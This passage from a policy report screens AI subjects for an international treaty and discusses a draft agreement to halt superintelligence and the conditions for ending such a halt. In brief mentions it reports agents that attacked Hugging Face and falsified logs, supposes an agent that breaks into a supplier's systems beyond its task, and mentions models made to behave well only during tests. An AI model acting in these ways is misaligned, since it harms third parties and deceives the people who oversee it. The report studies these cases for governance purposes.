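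These laws differ on which models are dangerous enough to regulate. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times as high. Other countries have no such law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found nothing relevant in South Africa, whose government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

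*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main international instruments and finds that only one, the Council of Europe's convention, is designed to be binding. Eighteen countries and the European Union have signed it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The convention covers AI systems in general, and the survey of middle powers notes that its signatories took on no duty aimed at general-purpose models.

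National laws are therefore better evidence of what governments will demand of their own companies than of what they think they owe other governments. They also cover some subjects much better than others. Several require incident reports or tests, but none described here limits the size of a training run.

Almost every frontier AI subject fails the last of the older tests, freedom from political obstacles. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said afterwards that the meeting would not change America's basic choice to compete with China (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump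 As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

### Waiting for practice and avoiding politics

A committee that insisted on developed state practice might have to wait too long. The ILC took 20 years to produce a convention on the law of treaties, while developers replace AI models within months. States may also have no safe way to build up practice on some risks. They learned how to treat foreign diplomats over centuries of minor quarrels, but the first clear case of an AI-assisted epidemic could kill a great many people.

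Rules written too early may regulate the wrong thing. An AI treaty written in 2020 would probably have included little about agents, because hardly anyone was using them. This is a good reason to keep technical details in an annex that governments can easily amend, but not to wait for practice on everything. States made treaties on outer space and banned blinding lasers without a long record of practice, because they knew what they wanted to allow and forbid. Existing national laws still help show which wording companies can follow.

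Avoiding political subjects has a different drawback. The League's experts avoided them in the 1920s, leaving out war, neutrality and the definition of political crimes. A committee that did the same today would keep methods for testing AI systems on its list but drop limits on the most capable systems, only because governments and companies have so much at stake in those systems.

There is a serious case for the experts' caution. A failed conference can weaken rules that were starting to form, as France warned in 1931, and it takes up the time of officials who could have finished something easier. Modest technical work can also help countries reach harder agreements later. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists helped later arms control by working together on ways to verify nuclear tests.

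But the United States and the Soviet Union also made treaties on missile defences in 1972 and on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and few subjects are more political. Each government wanted to restrain the other and could check at least some of what the other did. Whether the main rivals want the same outcome would be a better test than whether a subject is political.

### What AI researchers would add

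Bucknall and colleagues discuss why rivals cooperate on technology they also compete over. One reason is that some risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone. Another is that both sides may want to avoid a misunderstanding. A leading country may even give safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It did so because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

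They also identify four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Because the paper is about joint research rather than treaties, it is more useful for identifying where governments could start cooperating than for predicting which treaties they would sign.

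Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth proposed in 2022 that governments judge arms control for AI by whether both sides want it and whether it is technically feasible, including whether compliance can be verified. This is close to the League's "desirable and realizable", but it adds a requirement for verification that the League's experts mostly did not need. Ship captains will notice if a country refuses to let foreign ships pass, but outsiders looking at a building full of computers may not be able to tell that a country is secretly training a forbidden model there.

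Verification can also reveal too much. An inspector might need to confirm that a data centre is running an existing model and not training a new one, without getting the chance to copy either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines technical controls on chips for several settings, including a treaty with an inspection body like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. It finds that such a body has quite different requirements for chips than a national regulator does. This is plausible, since a regulator can order a company to open its records and a foreign inspector usually cannot.

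Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for concentrating on the few states that matter most. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed draft treaty on the subject. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before someone else did. The two countries are therefore essential to a limit on training, but they could not maintain one by themselves for long.

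### Six subjects screened

The table rates AI subjects on the criteria where they differ most. The ratings are this report's own, based on evidence up to the end of November 2026. The table gives no total score because one low rating can be enough to prevent a treaty.

| Subject | Harm across borders | State practice | Concrete rule | Rivals' common interest | Checks that protect secrets | Result |
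|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | Passes |
| Common testing standards | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Passes for shared methods, not yet for binding standards |
| AI help with biological and chemical weapons | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Passes for a narrow duty on governments |
| Agents acting outside their authorised scope | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Passes only as part of incident notification |
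| AI in nuclear command | High | Medium | High | High | Low | Passes for a declaration, not a verified treaty |
| Limit or halt on training | High | Low | High | Low | Medium | Fails for now |

**Incident notification** has the strongest official support, because the United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for it. It could start with two members and still be useful.

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is also an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later.

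Governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A treaty should probably cover only accidents at first, because no government will report its own cyber operations.

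*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests an international risk scale modelled on the seven-level scale for nuclear events. Such a scale would give officials a simple threshold, such as "notify at level 3". But engineers can measure a release of radiation, and there is no comparable unit for the harm an AI system does.

The rating would fall if either government used a warning to justify sanctions or publicly embarrass the other, because companies and officials would hide incidents. It would rise if both countries passed the domestic reporting rules that such a channel needs.

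**Common testing standards** are a weaker candidate for a treaty. The United States expects to exchange testing practices with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Since February 2025, the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary programme on advanced AI, has had a framework for companies to report on their own conduct. These efforts show that governments and companies are willing to compare methods.

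A binding standard needs more than this, because the methods are still changing and a test that is adequate today may miss what next year's models can do. A treaty could require governments to ensure that developers test their models, and leave the methods to an annex. The case for binding standards would be stronger if laboratories in several countries could test the same model separately and reach the same result, and weaker if developers found ways to make a model behave well only during tests.

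**AI help with biological and chemical weapons** is unusual because treaties already ban the weapons. Governments would only need to agree on what AI developers must do to keep their models from helping people make them. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. Rival governments also have an especially clear common interest here, since none of them benefits if terrorists get these weapons.

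Verification is the main difficulty. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no inspectors, and its members have accused one another of violations for years. AI models pose a further problem because testers need to know which advice is dangerous to tell whether a model gives it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing tests for dangerous advice could reveal sensitive national security information.

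A narrow treaty could avoid some of this. It would require each government to ensure that its developers test whether their models give dangerous help with biology or chemistry, and block such help. Governments would not have to share the test questions, so other countries would have to take much of the result on trust. A method of proving that a model had passed without revealing the test would improve the rating. Good evidence that models add little to what people can learn from textbooks would reduce the need for a treaty.

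**Agents acting outside their authorised scope** caused some of the most serious known incidents of 2026. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their actions. Before the September summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American and Chinese officials had discussed uncontrolled agents as one reason for a formal channel, according to the news site Arab48. *Governance by Design* (2026) reports that countries in the Hiroshima process adopted a plan in March to extend it to agents.

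Existing cybercrime treaties mainly cover intentional acts, which leaves a gap when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a company asks an agent to find flaws in the company's website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers in another country to get a password. The company did not intend this, and nobody can prosecute the agent. But "authorised scope" is hard to define because people often give agents vague instructions. Governments would also have to see private instructions and records to check whether an agent had exceeded its scope.

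States could agree sooner on how to respond after an AI agent causes harm in another country. The government of the country where the agent runs could have a duty to warn the victim and to have the company stop the agent and preserve its records. These duties would fit into an agreement on notification. A separate treaty would become more realistic if several countries passed laws on how developers must contain agents, and if there were a reliable way to trace an agent to its operator.

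**AI in nuclear command** has the shortest rule, which is that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders agreed on this in November 2024. After the Shenzhen meeting two years later, Bessent announced a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". The two governments may therefore have agreed on less than Bessent announced.

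Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because no nuclear power will let a rival examine its command system. The rule also leaves out a good deal. For example, an AI system might interpret the radar data and recommend a response, and a president might have only minutes to question it before making the final decision.

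A declaration is still worth having, since it requires little of governments and gives officers a reason to object to a reckless design. It would be stronger if Russia joined. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Agreement on which tasks AI may perform in warning and planning would improve the rating more than another general statement.

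**A limit or halt on training** fails mainly because the leading governments do not want one. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A cap on training would be much more than a moderate regulation.

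The subject does better on other criteria. A cap can be a single number, and the chips needed for large training runs are expensive and come from few suppliers, so governments have something physical to track. The rating would change if the US and Chinese governments each said publicly that they would accept a cap if the other did. A working method of checking chips would also help, but it would not persuade a government that expects to win the race, while a disaster that both governments blamed on a frontier model might.

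### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote their draft for governments that had already changed their minds. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until it is safe to do so. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

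The draft limits the total number of operations used to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run
- below 10²², there are no restrictions

The upper threshold is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the threshold allows. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one on that scale.

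To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen might be a reasonable number because that many chips would need roughly two weeks to reach the monitored threshold and four years to reach the prohibited one, assuming each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

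The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and this is its most controversial part. The ban is there because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. If that continued, a result that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then achieve it without approval or monitoring. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

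The most obvious objection is that the governments concerned would not sign. Scher and colleagues accept this but think that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that governments could start with confidence-building measures and go further as support grew. The gradual approach is sensible, but understanding the risk may not be enough, because each government could accept that the danger is real and still conclude that it would be worse if its rival built superintelligence first. They answer that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, but a government that expects to control what it builds will not find this convincing.

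Critics can also dispute the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. But someone who puts the risk at 1% could still support strong precautions, since governments regulate nuclear power stations against much smaller risks. The disagreement is more about whether the precautions should include halting the technology for decades and losing whatever medicines and wealth it would have produced.

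Another objection is that the agreement could help authoritarian governments by centralising computing and monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral control would reduce the danger. The comparison is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

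Enforcement carries risks too. The draft would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, and members could escalate from sanctions to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. If the project belonged to a nuclear power, trying to stop it might start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent. This is perhaps the hardest problem in the draft, because without enforcement a halt would mostly restrain the countries that chose to comply.

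Some critics would rather delay a pause until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a late agreement would be harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and by then there will be more chips to find. This strong reply also applies to milder proposals. Governments that don't want a cap now could still start recording where large numbers of chips are, so that a later cap would be possible.

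### How a limit would end

A government deciding whether to join a treaty would want to know how it could get out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found that none states the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. This gap matters more for AI than for most weapons, because hardly anyone hopes to resume making biological weapons, but many people want the benefits of better AI.

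He rated possible conditions for relaxing a cap on training. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether AI has become safe enough. The table shows five of his seven types of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
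| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be poor measures of safety. For example, everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that does not make AI safer. A period without incidents is also weak evidence, because only models the agreement allowed would be in use. Somebody who wanted to prolong the cap could also cause an incident deliberately. Scher and colleagues would require several conditions together, including a long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and a consensus among experts. Governments might not accept a decision by experts that they could not overrule.

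Finke recommends a compromise in which the cap would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

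This is more realistic than asking governments to agree in advance to a halt of unknown length. But it gives a lot of power to a country that wants to resume training, because that country can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. It could also build data centres while the cap was in force and give notice only when they were ready, which would leave the others four months to catch up.
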